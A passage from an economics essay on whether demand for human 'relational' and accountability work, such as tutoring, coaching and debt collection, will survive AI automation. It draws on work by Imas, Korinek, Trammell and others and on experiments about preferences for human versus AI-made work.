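This doesn't require a job to be entirely relational. In an example Imas gives on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, AI has automated a doctor's paperwork, but patients still want the doctor to deliver the diagnosis. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* notes that musicians still get paid to play in bars a century after the self-playing piano was invented, even when they sound much worse than a recording.

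Imas predicts that the relational sector will keep a substantial share of spending and jobs in rich countries, but not that workers as a whole will keep their current share of income. The direct evidence on preferences has little to do with accountability. In one of Imas's experiments, people valued a human-made art print 44% more if it was the only copy, compared with 21% for an AI-made print. This suggests that people care about owning something unique, but the experiment didn't test whether they would pay for someone to hold them accountable.

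Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call work that people want from humans, even though machines could do it better and more cheaply, "nostalgic jobs." They set out three conditions for such jobs to survive:

- People must be able to tell humans from machines.
- They must still prefer humans when machines do the job as well or better.
- They must have enough income to pay for human services.

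The condition that people can tell a human from an AI may no longer hold, since several students in Vu and colleagues' study thought their human tutor sounded like an AI. A company may have to pay for video calls or in-person meetings to convince people that its tutors are human, which would make human accountability more expensive.

No single employer controls whether the income condition is met. Korinek told Sablik in *Anton Korinek* (2025) that governments should have plans ready in case AI dramatically lowers the value of labor. If that happens, the people who would most like a human tutor or coach may be unable to afford one, unless they receive income from capital or the state.

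### The case against

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in workers' share of income but not stop it. He starts with an example in which it does stop the fall. Satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work. The maximum satisfaction from machine-made goods is ten times the maximum from human work.

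If L stays at 1 because the number of people is limited, about 52% of spending goes to human work when K is 5, and about 99% when K is 10. At that point, people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, so its price collapses.

Trammell thinks this example misleads because it holds the range of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. AI could invent new goods much faster.

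Human services also take up customers' time, which may become more valuable as the alternatives improve. Trammell points out that many people would not choose a slow, bumpy horse ride over a car even if the horse were free. A human coach could lose customers for the same reason, since someone who can get good advice from an AI in two minutes may not want an hour-long weekly video call even if it were free.

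Some recent evidence also goes against the idea that people prefer human work for its own sake. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design simple computer games with an AI's help and let others pay to play them. In the first study, players would pay an average of 47 cents for a game an AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one a person had designed. Across the studies, telling players who had designed a game did not clearly change how much more they would pay for the AI's games, which was 6.8 cents without the information and 6.0 cents with it. Human designers also did no better when players knew that the designers would receive the money.

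But a game's designer never finds out whether the player gave up, while a coach or tutor knows whether someone has done the work. So people could not care who made their games and still try harder for a human coach.

### Who wants the human

Much of this debate assumes that the customer wants a human and pays for one. That fits a therapist or a ballet dancer, but it often doesn't fit jobs that involve holding people accountable. Borrowers don't pay for debt collectors and would usually rather not hear from them. Lenders pay, and only because the calls bring in money.

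On Patel's podcast, Imas says that the case for relational work holds only if replacing the human makes the result less valuable, unlike replacing a horse with an engine. Debt collection is closer to the horse's case, since a repaid loan is worth the same whoever collected it. The lender will switch to anything that gets the same repayment for less, even if borrowers feel no obligation to an AI. For example, it could use AI callers and offer borrowers 10 yuan off for paying promptly. If 60% of borrowers took the offer, the discount would cost an average of 6 yuan per borrower, about half of what the human caller costs on the 2,000-yuan debt in the example above. AI may therefore take over many of these jobs despite motivating people less.

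Familiarity with AI could also reduce the demand for human workers, even if people never feel answerable to machines. Choi and colleagues think people may start to assume that every remote caller is a machine. If they do, or if they start to assume the same of remote tutors, employers will have less reason to pay for humans in those jobs.

Some people would also rather not have a human involved. In *Human or Robot?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyzed 241,517 deliveries from stations run by the Chinese company Alibaba, where customers could choose a robot or a human courier. Customers were more likely to choose a human in bad weather and a robot for packages whose contents they might want to keep private. Those who chose robots may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, much as some students prefer to make mistakes in front of an AI.

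In services that people choose for themselves, such as coaching, human workers lose customers because of this discomfort. But a borrower who would feel less judged by an AI can choose one only if the lender offers it, and the lender has a reason not to offer one if feeling judged helps get people to repay.
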